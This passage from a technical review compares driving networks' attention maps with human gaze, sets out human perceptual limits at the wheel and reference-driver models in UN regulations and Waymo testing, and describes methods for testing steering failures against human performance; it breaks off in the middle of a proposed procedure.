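The measured match between a network's attention and human gaze also depends on how the heat map is drawn. *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents* (Karim, Li and Qin, 2021) compared heat maps from a crash-warning network with the gaze of 12 people watching 100 dashcam videos. On the accident videos, the NSS for the same network was 1.23 with the saliency method Grad-CAM but only 0.10 with Eigen-CAM. A study using only Eigen-CAM might have concluded that the network relied on entirely different parts of the scene from those people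 looked at.

### Gaze in the seconds before an accident

The match between people and models might matter most just before a crash. Ryu and Wallraven took 50 accident videos and 50 uneventful ones from DADA-2000 and cut each into five overlapping two-second clips, spanning 6.5 to 0.5 seconds before the event. An eye tracker recorded the gaze of thirty licensed drivers as they watched the clips and judged whether an accident was about to happen. Five general-purpose vision-language models from 2025, none of them built to steer a car, did the same task.

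People's scores rose from 0.46 in the earliest clips to 0.88 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two best models started higher, at about 0.55, but only reached 0.62. People overtook all the models in the middle clip, centred 3.5 seconds before the event.

Ryu and Wallraven describe this as a critical window in which human attention shifts and the models fail to adapt. The claim about human attention has some support. In the accident videos, the correlation between different viewers' gaze rose from 0.71 in the middle clip to 0.74 in the next, while it did not change significantly in the uneventful videos. It had been 0.75 in the clip before the middle one, so the viewers' gaze seems to have spread out briefly and then converged again, though both changes are small.

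The evidence about the models is weaker. Ryu and Wallraven ranked seven kinds of object, such as vehicles, people and sky, by how strongly each model's heat map highlighted them, and compared the ranking with the viewers'. The best open model, InternVL-3, agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, but this gap stayed the same throughout the six seconds. The figure of 3.5 seconds before the event therefore describes the gap in accident prediction better than any gap in attention. In individual clips, though, agreement dropped when viewers shifted their gaze to something new, such as an overpass.

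In the accident videos, the models' attention rankings were no closer to people's in clips the models judged well than in clips they judged badly. Only one of the six combinations of video type and prompting method showed a relationship between human-like attention and judgement, and it involved uneventful driving.

In other recent studies, researchers asked models to predict where people will look. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026), GPT-4o's predictions correlated with recorded gaze at 0.515, although it had no training on eye-tracking data. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that general-purpose models prioritise much the same places as people searching for an object, even when the object is absent. The second study used still images, so its relevance to driving is untested.

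With gaze training, *FocusDrive* reached correlations of 0.64 on normal driving, 0.67 on braking events and 0.52 on accidents. These figures measure how much a model has learned about human gaze, but a model could predict perfectly that a driver will look at a cyclist and still plan a path that doesn't account for the cyclist.

### Training driving models on human gaze

*Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model guided by Human Attention* (Xia, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of using gaze to decide which parts of the picture a driving model processes in more detail. The design copies the eye, which sees sharply only in a small central area called the fovea. The model processes the whole frame at a tenth of its original width and height. A network trained on BDD-A uses this blurred picture to predict where a driver would look, and the model then adds two sharp patches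 from those places. The model predicts the car's speed one second ahead and does not steer.

| Sharp patches | Average speed error (km/h) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| At random places | 11.2 |
| In the centre | 9.4 |
| At the two places with the highest predicted gaze | 9.1 |
| Drawn at random in proportion to predicted gaze | 8.5 |

Predicted gaze helped, but taking patches from the two places where it was highest reduced the error by only 0.3 km/h compared with using the centre of the image. Varying the patches helped more, because the two highest points were usually next to each other and hardly moved between frames. When the researchers sampled patches much more evenly, following predicted gaze less closely, the error was still only 8.7 km/h.

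This study's best evidence for using gaze is that the improvement was significantly larger when the driver had to react to pedestrians. All the results are open-loop, so they do not show whether the model would have avoided the pedestrians.

Zhuang and colleagues tested gaze training in closed loop. For the first 500 training steps, they penalized the KL divergence between the network's attention map and predicted human gaze. They then removed the penalty and let the attention map change. The table gives the share of trials the network completed without a collision in a town not used in training.

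| Training | Following a car | Turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 18% | 33% |
| Imitation, then rewards | 46% | 23% |
| Rewards and gaze | 62% | 65% |

These improvements are large, but each figure averages only five training runs, and the runs varied widely. For following a car, the standard deviation with gaze training was 48 percentage points.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether the guidance had to come from people. In four scenarios where parked or passing vehicles hid a pedestrian or another car, they replaced the gaze maps with heat maps from a standard saliency method or with random masks. The average success rate was 75% with gaze maps, 72% with saliency maps, 56% with no guidance and 51% with random masks. Most of the benefit seems to come from directing the network to relevant objects, which Porres and colleagues also did using masks from the simulator.

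*FocusDrive* provides similar evidence. Its planner scored 91.1 out of 100 when trained with human-marked objects in 13% of scenes, compared with 90.2 for a version that reasoned only in text. People deliberately chose which objects to mark as relevant, without an eye tracker.

### Should a driving model look where people look?

Gaze maps leave out much of what drivers notice. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that experienced drivers can control a car using only peripheral vision, which covers everything outside the small area the eyes point at. A driver may therefore steer by the lane lines without looking directly at them. If a steering model's attention map highlights those lines and the gaze map does not, the model and the driver could still be using the same information. Drivers also sometimes fail to notice what they look at, as when they look straight at a motorcycle and then pull out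 in front of it.

Pal and colleagues argue that human gaze is the wrong target for a vehicle. Drivers tend to look away once they realise that an approaching car or pedestrian is unlikely to hit them, which Pal and colleagues consider a major cause of accidents. A computer can track every relevant object until it leaves the picture, because it has no single point of focus. They add that billboards distract drivers, and that a network trained on gaze mostly learns to highlight the centre of the road.

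Their alternative, SAGE, adds the outlines of all detected cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and similar objects to the recorded gaze map. They keep the gaze because outlines alone would give every object equal weight and leave the map blank on an empty country road. In one example, networks trained on gaze alone highlighted the car ahead but missed a pedestrian crossing illegally, while the network trained on the combined maps highlighted both.

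A vehicle need not copy the limits of the human eye, but SAGE predicts attention maps and does not drive, so it cannot show that covering more objects makes a car safer. In an attention layer, highlighting every parked car also leaves less weight for the one that is pulling out. Human gaze contains some information about which objects are urgent that object outlines lack.

Zhuang and colleagues describe a gaze-trained network that hit the car ahead in a bend while its attention map stayed bright on the corner. Human drivers also look at the inside of a bend, but they can usually see the car ahead without looking directly at it. The network may have copied where people look without having anything like the peripheral vision that makes it safe to look there. Nobody masked the corner to check whether the network's attention to it caused the collision.

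A model can also drive well when its attention map looks nothing like human gaze, as CIL++ did with its unreadable maps. A mismatch between the two on familiar roads is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model.

A mismatch between a network's attention and human gaze may be a better warning of failure on unfamiliar roads than on familiar ones. Zhuang and colleagues' networks completed 71% of left turns in the training town, both with and without gaze training. The attention map of the network trained without gaze highlighted the pavement instead of the oncoming car. In a new town, that network's success rate fell to 33%, while the rate with gaze training fell only to 65%.

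### What a match or a mismatch can show

A match between a model's attention map and drivers' gaze makes it more plausible that the model uses the same cues as a driver, provided that the map matches gaze better than a fixed average gaze map does and still matches it in frames where drivers looked away from the centre of the road. The match does not show that those cues caused the steering. People may also find the map more convincing than they should. In a survey by Zhuang and colleagues, 80 people ranked videos of the gaze-trained network as the easiest to understand and the safest, yet the network failed in more than a third of its trials in the unseen town.

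A mismatch between a model's heat map and a driver's gaze has at least three possible explanations. The model may be using a different cue, the heat map may misrepresent the model, or the driver may have noticed something without looking at it. Researchers can help to separate these by editing the scene. If removing a cyclist from the image changes the steering, the model was responding to the cyclist, even if the heat map is dark there. The same test could settle why Kim and Bansal's maps were dark over oncoming lanes.

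A model that uses exactly the cues drivers look at could still fail where they would not, for example because its camera cannot pick out a dark coat at night. Whether the model and drivers fail in the same scenes must be measured separately, and the answer depends on what drivers can see.

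## What are the limits of human sight at the wheel?

Human drivers see worst at night, in fog and when something is approaching from far away. But poor sight is only one reason drivers fail. A driver who hits a cyclist at dusk may have been unable to see the cyclist, may have been paying attention to something else while the cyclist was in plain view, or may have noticed the cyclist but misjudged how quickly the gap was closing.

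The phrase "plausible human limits" often covers all of these cases, but strictly speaking a perceptual limit applies only when the eye cannot detect the signal. This difference matters when a human driver is the standard for an automated one, because a careful driver can pay attention, and can slow down when distances are hard to judge, but cannot react to something they cannot see.

### Detail, contrast and the edges of vision

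People with normal sight can resolve details about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) across. Drivers in Great Britain must be able to read a number plate at 20 metres, where the strokes of the letters are 2.4 arcminutes wide, so people can legally drive with eyesight well below normal. A pedestrian half a metre wide appears wider than those strokes even at 500 metres. Sharp sight therefore matters for reading signs but rarely determines whether a driver can see a person on the road.

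Contrast matters more. In fog, the contrast C between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance D:

C = C₀ · e^(−kD)

Here C₀ is the contrast close up and k depends on how thick the fog is. Meteorologists usually define the limit of visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If that distance is 50 metres, a dark car 25 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast. In good light, people in laboratories can detect contrasts of 1% or less. Someone who needs only 1% would see the car at 77 metres in this fog, only 27 metres farther than someone who needs 5%.

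The fovea covers only 2 degrees, about the width of a car at 50 metres, according to Kotseruba and Tsotsos. Outside it, drivers can often detect things they cannot identify. They may notice a group of people at the kerb, and even which way the group is facing, but not be able to tell the individuals apart. Reaction times and miss rates rise with distance from the line of sight, and drivers who have to rely on peripheral vision respond slowly when the car ahead brakes.

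Darkness and glare reduce contrast so much that drivers can miss nearby pedestrians. In *Limitations in Drivers' Ability to Recognize Pedestrians at Night*, Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry (2005) asked people driving on a closed road to report when they recognised a pedestrian. Drivers using dipped headlights and facing glare recognised only 5% of pedestrians dressed in black. Without glare, they recognised every pedestrian who wore reflective strips placed to show how the limbs moved. A single figure for how far people can see at night would therefore be misleading.

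Glare also impairs a driver's sight after the oncoming headlights have passed. Recovery usually takes a few seconds, and longer for older drivers. At 90 km/h, a car travels 25 metres every second.

### Noticing that something is getting closer

A driver can see the car ahead perfectly well without seeing that the gap is closing. The main cue is looming, the growth of the object's image in the eye. An object of width W at distance D takes up an angle of about W/D radians. If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at the rate

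θ̇ = W · v / D²

Levulis (2016) gives the threshold for noticing this growth as 0.003 to 0.006 radians per second. Rearranging the formula gives the distance at which an approach becomes noticeable:

D = √(W · v / θ̇)

For a driver travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) towards a stationary car 1.8 metres wide, the lower threshold gives D = √(1.8 × 27.8 / 0.003) = 129 metres, or 4.6 seconds before impact. The table also shows the result for a narrower object and a smaller difference in speed.

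| Object ahead | Closing speed | Distance at 0.003 rad/s | Distance at 0.006 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 100 km/h | 129 m | 91 m |
| Motorcycle, 0.8 m wide | 100 km/h | 86 m | 61 m |
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 20 km/h | 58 m | 41 m |

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 97 metres to stop from 100 km/h. This driver stops well short of the car with the lower threshold but hits it at about 32 km/h with the higher one, and the motorcycle is too close to avoid with either. These outcomes assume the driver relies on looming alone. Brake lights, hazard lights or a queue further ahead would give an earlier warning.

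The threshold matters at very low speeds too. *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* (Wann, 2024) describes a driver in a queue who has left the handbrake off and does not notice their car rolling forwards. If the car ahead is 4 metres from the driver's eyes and the gap is closing at 2 centimetres per second, its image grows by only about 0.002 radians per second.

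People do not have one fixed threshold for noticing that a car ahead is getting closer. In *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues (2021) showed 22 people the back of a car on a screen, sized as if it were 20 or 40 metres away. The image then grew as it would if the car were braking gently, at 0.7 or 0.35 m/s², and the viewers pressed a key as soon as they saw it coming closer. This was a laboratory version of a test-track experiment in which Lamble and colleagues had people follow a real car and press the brake pedal.

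People responded at lower rates of image growth when the car was further away or braking more gently, so a fixed threshold doesn't explain their responses. The best explanation is that the brain adds up the looming signal over time and responds once the total is large enough. Apart from random noise, this total is how much the image has grown, so a slow approach can become noticeable without the image ever growing quickly. This account predicted response times better than a noisy threshold did for all but one of the participants.

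For a car 1.8 metres wide, a fixed threshold of 0.003 would predict detection at about 0.9 seconds in the fastest of the four conditions and 5.6 seconds in the slowest. When Markkula and colleagues set a fixed threshold at the average rate in their data, it predicted detection too early for fast approaches and too late for slow ones. They note that experts use fixed thresholds in court to argue about whether an attentive driver could have avoided a crash. In a slow approach, such a threshold could excuse a driver who should have noticed in time.

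### Missing what is in plain view

People who are looking out for a hazard can recognise one in well under a second. Wolfe and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards*, showed people short clips of real roads and measured how much video they needed. Viewers aged 20 to 25 needed 220 milliseconds to detect a hazard, while those aged 55 to 69 needed 403 milliseconds. To decide which way to steer to avoid it, the younger group needed 388 milliseconds and the older group 605.

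People who are not expecting a particular object can miss it even when they have plenty of time. Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern (2018), in *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles*, asked people to judge whether photographs of driving scenes were safe, and added an unexpected vehicle to the last photograph. When the vehicle was a taxi, 31% of viewers missed it, compared with 65% when it was a motorcycle.

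Crash investigators call the equivalent on the road a "looked but failed to see" error. It is mainly a failure of attention, but eyesight can contribute. Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that a motorcycle looks smaller than a car at the same distance and blends into road markings, signposts and trees, especially in peripheral vision. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to test whether people can see the motorcycle when they know where to look.

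Attention also affects how much a driver takes in at a glance. The useful field of view is the area from which a person can extract information without moving their eyes. Researchers usually put its diameter at about 30 degrees. It shrinks with age, fatigue and mental workload, and several studies have linked a smaller field in older drivers to a higher risk of crashing. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report more recent evidence that a heavy workload reduces performance across the whole field of vision instead of just narrowing it. A driver who is thinking about something else can therefore miss something straight ahead.

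### Misjudging speed and distance

Drivers also misjudge things they have noticed. Wann writes that people are poor at estimating distance, partly because having two eyes helps much less beyond about 10 metres. Estimates of the time left before a collision are also unreliable, even when the looming is well above threshold, and they vary more when more time is left.

Fog is the best-known example of misjudged speed, but experiments conflict on whether drivers underestimate or overestimate their speed in it. In *Speed Perception Fogs Up as Visibility Drops*, Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998) asked people to drive at set speeds in a simulator and found that they drove faster as the fog thickened. They probably thought they were driving more slowly than they were, because movement looks slower at low contrast.

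Pretto and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy Perception Slows Us Down*, objected that real fog does not lower contrast equally everywhere. It hides distant objects much more than near ones, and the nearby road moves through the driver's view fastest. When they simulated this, drivers overestimated their speed and slowed down. Their simulation is closer to real fog, and drivers can also check the speedometer, so there is little reason to treat speeding in fog as an unavoidable consequence of human eyesight.

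### The parts of the road that guide steering

Drivers need to see much less of the road to steer than to avoid a collision. In *Which Parts of the Road Guide Steering?*, Land and Horwood (1995) had people drive along a winding road in a simulator that hid everything except one or two horizontal strips, each one degree high. With only a strip of distant road, drivers matched the curves well but drifted within the lane. With only a near strip, they stayed in the lane but steered jerkily. With both, they drove about as well as when they could see the whole road.

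At moderate speed, the far strip showed the road roughly one second ahead of the car and the near strip about half a second ahead. Later simulator studies have not always reproduced the benefit of combining the strips, so the strips' exact positions are less certain than the general finding that drivers use near and distant parts of the road for different purposes.

Salvucci and Gray (2004) turned this finding into an equation in *A Two-Point Visual Control Model of Steering*. Their simulated driver uses the directions of just two points. The near point is in the centre of the lane a short way ahead. The far point can be the vanishing point of a straight road, the tangent point of a bend or the car in front. The driver turns the steering wheel at the rate

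φ̇ = k_f · θ̇_f + k_n · θ̇_n + k_I · θ_n

Here φ is the angle of the steering wheel, θ_f and θ_n are the directions of the far and near points relative to the driver's view straight ahead, and a dot over a symbol means its rate of change. The constants k_f, k_n and k_I set how strongly the driver responds to each term.

Suppose the car is travelling parallel to a straight road but too far to the left, with the near point 3 degrees to the right. Neither point is moving across the driver's view, so the first two terms are zero. The last term makes the driver turn the wheel to the right. As the car returns to the centre, the near point moves back to the left, the second term becomes negative and the driver straightens the wheel.

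The equation also accounts for the results with one strip. A driver without a far point gets no early warning of a bend and has to correct errors after they appear, which makes the steering jerky. A driver without a near point can follow the curve of the road but cannot correct the car's position in the lane.

This explains why people can steer well in conditions where they could not stop in time. In fog that leaves 30 metres of road visible, a driver at 60 km/h can see nearly two seconds ahead, which is enough for steering. Stopping from that speed takes about 45 metres, assuming the same reaction time and braking as before. Poor visibility is therefore a much better excuse for hitting a stationary car than for drifting out of a lane whose markings are still visible.

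### The competent and careful driver in UN Regulation 157

To compare an automated system with a human, regulators can use a reference driver, a mathematical model of how a competent person would respond. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving under specific conditions. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) includes two reference drivers in its guidance on when such a system must avoid a collision. A crash counts as preventable if the reference driver would avoid it in simulation. The table gives both reference drivers' values for a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead.

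| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the other car when | its centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | its predicted path crosses the driver's and the gap is too short |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to assess the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Brakes if | a collision is less than 2 s away | the gap is below a calculated safe distance |
| Maximum braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), reached in 0.6 s | 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² in an emergency |

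Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 30 km/h starts to move into its lane. Under model 1, the gap shrinks by 9.6 metres during the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, another 4.5 metres while the brakes build up to full force, and a final 2.4 metres before the speeds match. The crash is therefore preventable if the gap was at least 16.5 metres when the other car left the middle of its lane. At 15 metres, the crash counts as unpreventable by human standards, although UNECE expects automated systems to avoid some crashes of this kind.

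At these speeds, model 2 starts to brake gently once the gap falls below about 46 metres, provided the other car is moving across. At 40 metres it brakes at 1.8 m/s², whereas model 1 doesn't brake until the gap is less than 16.7 metres.

Neither model includes a limit on eyesight. In Model 1, the driver notices a sideways movement of 0.375 metres equally well at any distance and in any light. This is reasonable by day, since at 40 metres the movement covers about half a degree, roughly thirty times the smallest detail that a normal eye can resolve. At night or in fog, the model may overestimate what a human driver can see. UNECE mentions lighting only as an extra parameter that could be added to the scenarios.

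Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving. In each near-crash, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. Olleja and colleagues removed the driver's braking from the reconstructed event and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

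Model 1 braked in 34 of the events, typically half a second later than the human driver, and crashed in three. Model 2 avoided every crash but typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human, and once braked for a car still two lanes away. Model 1 crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its 1.15-second delay stays the same however urgent the situation is.

Some of the half-second difference may come from how Olleja and colleagues measured the human response. They counted it from the moment the car slowed by 0.2 m/s², which can happen when a driver just lifts their foot off the accelerator. This measurement choice does not explain the three crashes as easily. The human drivers were also not especially careful, since two thirds were under 35 and Olleja and colleagues think they were probably average or less safe than average.

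An automated system that only has to match model 1 could therefore crash where an ordinary driver would not. Model 2 could set the standard too high. It brakes for small movements that even a careful person would ignore, so it may avoid a later crash that no human would have avoided, and the automated system would then have to avoid that crash too.

### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo judges its robotaxis against a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), its response time depends on how quickly the danger develops:

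response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is the time between the first sign of a conflict and when it becomes obvious. If NIEON's response time were 0.3 seconds plus 0.8 times the ramp-up time (both values are invented), it would respond in 0.7 seconds to a car that takes half a second to swerve in, and in 1.9 seconds to one that takes two seconds to drift in. Model 1 in Regulation 157 lacks this adjustment for urgency.

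Waymo fitted the model to the response times of human drivers who had their eyes on the road, so it reflects the limits of their eyesight only indirectly. Lowering the parameter a makes the standard stricter, much like comparing the car with a faster-reacting group of drivers. Choosing how quickly the reference driver should react is therefore partly a decision about acceptable risk.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) simulated real fatal crashes from Arizona. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either Waymo's automated system or NIEON, Waymo's own model of a driver who never looks away. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's system prevented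 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The model therefore implies that more than a third of these crashes were unavoidable even for a driver who never looked away.

### What the rules require in late 2026

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping systems. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, lists two parts, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. Manufacturers must make a documented case that their system is safe, backed by testing and continued monitoring.

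Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 or soon after.

The minimum standard of safety is again a competent and careful human driver, according to Bennett Jones. The draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows manufacturers to compare their system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour or combine the two. They must explain their choice, and no approach is presumed to be better. A vote on the guidance is due in March 2027, according to a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs.

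In the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government proposes a similar standard, that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The ten draft principles include detecting and responding to hazards and adapting to the road and weather, but they set no minimum distance or contrast at which a vehicle must detect something.

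The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. It expects British roads to have too few self-driving vehicles in the short to medium term to show whether they had met such a target. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) gives 9 September as the closing date of the consultation and expects the final principles to go to Parliament in 2027.

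Under the tenth principle, manufacturers that compare a vehicle with human drivers should use data representing British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey traffic rules. A manufacturer therefore could not excuse a vehicle's failure to detect a cyclist on the grounds that distracted people miss cyclists too. It could still argue that the cyclist was too dark for any driver to see, but it would need evidence of what people can see in those conditions. The draft principles do not require the manufacturer to show why the vehicle steered as it did, because the government decided against a separate principle on explainability and thinks other parts of the regulatory system should cover it.

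## How can a steering failure be tested against human limits?

Researchers can test a steering failure against human limits by showing people the camera frames the model received and checking whether they would have steered wrongly too. Most parts of such a test exist, but they come from research on image recognition and hazard detection. An April 2026 survey of driver models nevertheless describes attention-based steering models as already helping with this comparison.

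### A claim that its citation does not support

In that survey, Rahmani and colleagues write that attention-based architectures make end-to-end steering explainable and help verify whether a model's "failures correspond to plausible human perceptual limitations". They cite "Kultrera et al." (reference 202) for this, but the entry mixes up two papers. Its title belongs to the SAGE paper by Pal, Mondal and Christensen. Its author list nearly matches that of the paper by Cultrera and colleagues, who tested an attention model in CARLA, but it misspells the first author's name and lists Stefano Pini instead of Pietro Pala.

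Neither paper compares a model's failures with human perception. Cultrera and colleagues had no human participants, gaze recordings or measurements of what people can see. They argue that engineers need to find out what caused a car's mistakes, but their published maps illustrate the four navigation commands, not failed drives.

Pal and colleagues discuss human limits only as reasons for a car not to copy human gaze. SAGE does not steer, so it has no steering failures to compare with a driver's.

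The survey's claim is better read as a proposal. An attention map may help identify the cue a model missed, but only an experiment with people can show whether they would have missed it too.

### How much change people tolerate in an image

The closest to a working test comes from research on recognising objects in photographs. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) start from the rule that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's either. To apply the rule, they needed a measure of visual change and an experiment to find how much change people tolerate.

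They define visual change as

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of how good an altered picture looks compared with the original. It is 1 for a perfect copy and falls towards 0 as the picture gets worse. Δᵥ is set to zero if people cannot see the change or if it improves the picture. Using one scale for all kinds of change matters because the same adjustment can have opposite effects. For example, brightening makes a car easier to see in a dark photograph but harder to see in a bright one.

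About 2,000 people took part online. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise to limit further processing in the brain. Participants then decided whether the photograph showed a car. The researchers altered the photographs in eight ways, using 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each type of alteration. Five people judged every image, which gave 80,000 answers, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

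The researchers then sorted the altered images by Δᵥ and looked for two thresholds. At the first, t_c, people's accuracy drops significantly below their accuracy on the originals. At the second, t_p, their answers start to differ significantly more often from those given for the originals. The table leaves out brightness, for which the paper gives conflicting values.

| Change to the photograph | Accuracy drops at Δᵥ of | Answers start to change at Δᵥ of |
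|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Random colour changes | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People could still pick out cars in extremely blurred photographs. The two contrast thresholds are far apart, which can happen if about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

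Each threshold gives a requirement for the machine:

accuracy on images with Δᵥ ≤ t_c must be at least the accuracy on the originals

share of answers unchanged at Δᵥ ≤ t_p must be at least the share unchanged after a minimal alteration

The first requirement needs correct labels for the test images. The second compares the machine only with itself, so it would also work on unlabelled road video.

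None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. A network passes only if the results show that it meets the requirements, so failing does not prove that its performance declined. When Hu and colleagues added noise to photographs, the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, went from 99.53% to 99.08%. The drop of 0.45 percentage points was smaller than its standard deviation of 0.61 points. ResNet50 failed because the researchers could not rule out a decline, although they had not demonstrated one.

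Other networks did clearly worse. On a set of very small images, one network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the researchers changed the contrast by amounts that had not affected people. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later tested 14 kinds of image corruption and concluded that the gap between networks and people is larger than earlier benchmarks had suggested.

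### From recognising cars to steering

All of this concerns recognition rather than steering. A network that recognises every car may still steer into one, and a person can follow a blurred road edge without being able to name anything beside it. However, Hu and colleagues write that the definitions apply to any vision task with a suitable measure of performance, so steering error could replace accuracy.

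The human data would be harder to reuse because the thresholds depend on the images. For frost, human accuracy dropped at 0.84 on ordinary photographs but at 0.61 on very small ones. Researchers would need to run new experiments with images from the model's camera. Hu and colleagues suggest that one set of human results could then be used for other road images from the same area and a similar camera.

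Their method is also not enough for a steering test. It uses still images, so it cannot cover the slow approaches that drivers notice too late. And it compares averages over many images, so it cannot show whether a person would have failed in a particular scene.

Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method to tasks with several outputs. A network that detects people has to locate each one and then classify what it has located, so they split its precision into two factors:

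precision of detection = precision of localisation × precision of classification once located

Separate timed experiments tested how well human participants locate and classify people, which shows where a network falls short of human performance. Two networks had the same average precision for detecting people, 0.39, but their scores differed for how fully they met the requirements. On a scale from 0 to 1, one scored 0.77 for locating people and 0.84 for classifying them, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73.

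Driving failures have similar parts, since a model may miss a cyclist or respond to the cyclist but steer badly. The *DecompoVision* method doesn't need access to a network's internal calculations, but it needs a separate output for each part. An end-to-end steering model outputs only a steering command, so a wrong command could come from either fault.

### Measuring whether failures coincide

A model and a driver could each fail in a tenth of all scenes without sharing a single failure. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it for comparing networks with people by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters:

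κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of scenes in which both observers succeed or both fail. Expected agreement is the share in which two unrelated observers with the same accuracies, p₁ and p₂, would agree by chance:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

A score of 1 means the two always fail together. A score of 0 means their failures overlap as often as expected by chance, and a negative score means they overlap less often than that.

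Suppose a model and a person each steer through 100 scenes and each fail in 10, with six failures in common.

| | Person succeeds | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model succeeds | 86 | 4 |
| Model fails | 4 | 6 |

They agree in 92 scenes, so the observed agreement is 0.92. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which gives κ = 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. Much of the raw agreement is expected because both usually succeed. Two unrelated observers with the same success rates would agree in 82 scenes on average and share one failure.

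In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ as the probability that one observer copies the other's result instead of responding independently, if both are equally accurate. In the example, the model behaves as if it copied the person's success or failure in 56% of scenes and failed at random in a tenth of the rest.

This simple reading does not hold when the accuracies differ. If the model fails in 30 scenes and the person in 10, and the model's failures include all 10 of the person's, κ is only 0.41, the highest value possible with those failure counts. If either observer never fails while the other sometimes does, κ is zero. A low κ can therefore mean that the model fails more often than people do, rather than in different scenes, so researchers should always report both accuracies with it.

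The score is also imprecise in small tests. Klein and colleagues estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping. They recalculate κ many times, each time on scenes drawn at random from the test results, with repeats allowed. For the example of 100 scenes, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Chance alone would produce six or more shared failures only about three times in 100,000, so the overlap is almost certainly real, but its strength remains very uncertain.

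Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials, with accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%. Even with 400 trials, the interval is about 0.2 wide. The example's 100 scenes are a tenth of the recommended minimum, and its accuracies are at the upper limit. A good steering model fails far less than a quarter of the time on ordinary roads, so researchers would have to choose difficult scenes. The resulting score would describe those scenes rather than everyday driving.

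Mixing easy and difficult scenes can inflate κ. Suppose that a model and a person each fail in 2% of 500 clear scenes and 40% of 500 foggy ones, and that their failures are unrelated within each group. They will still share about 80 failures, and κ across all 1,000 scenes will be 0.22, only because fog is hard for both. Researchers can avoid this by calculating κ separately for each density of fog.

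They also need to know how consistently people fail on the same cases as one another. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 networks with people naming objects in altered pictures, and found that people agreed well beyond chance on which pictures they got wrong. The networks agreed with each other even more, but in two of the three experiments with altered pictures their agreement with people was close to zero. Klein and colleagues reanalysed later data of the same kind and confirmed the gap between networks and people, although many of the differences between individual networks were too small to be reliable. If the agreement between two drivers is only 0.4, a steering model whose agreement with them is 0.35 fails in a very human pattern.

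### A procedure for steering models

These parts can be combined into a test for steering. The procedure below is a construction from them, not an established protocol.

1. Decide how large a steering error counts as a failure before looking at any results.
2. Record scenes with the model's own camera and prepare each one at several levels of difficulty, for example in increasingly thick fog.
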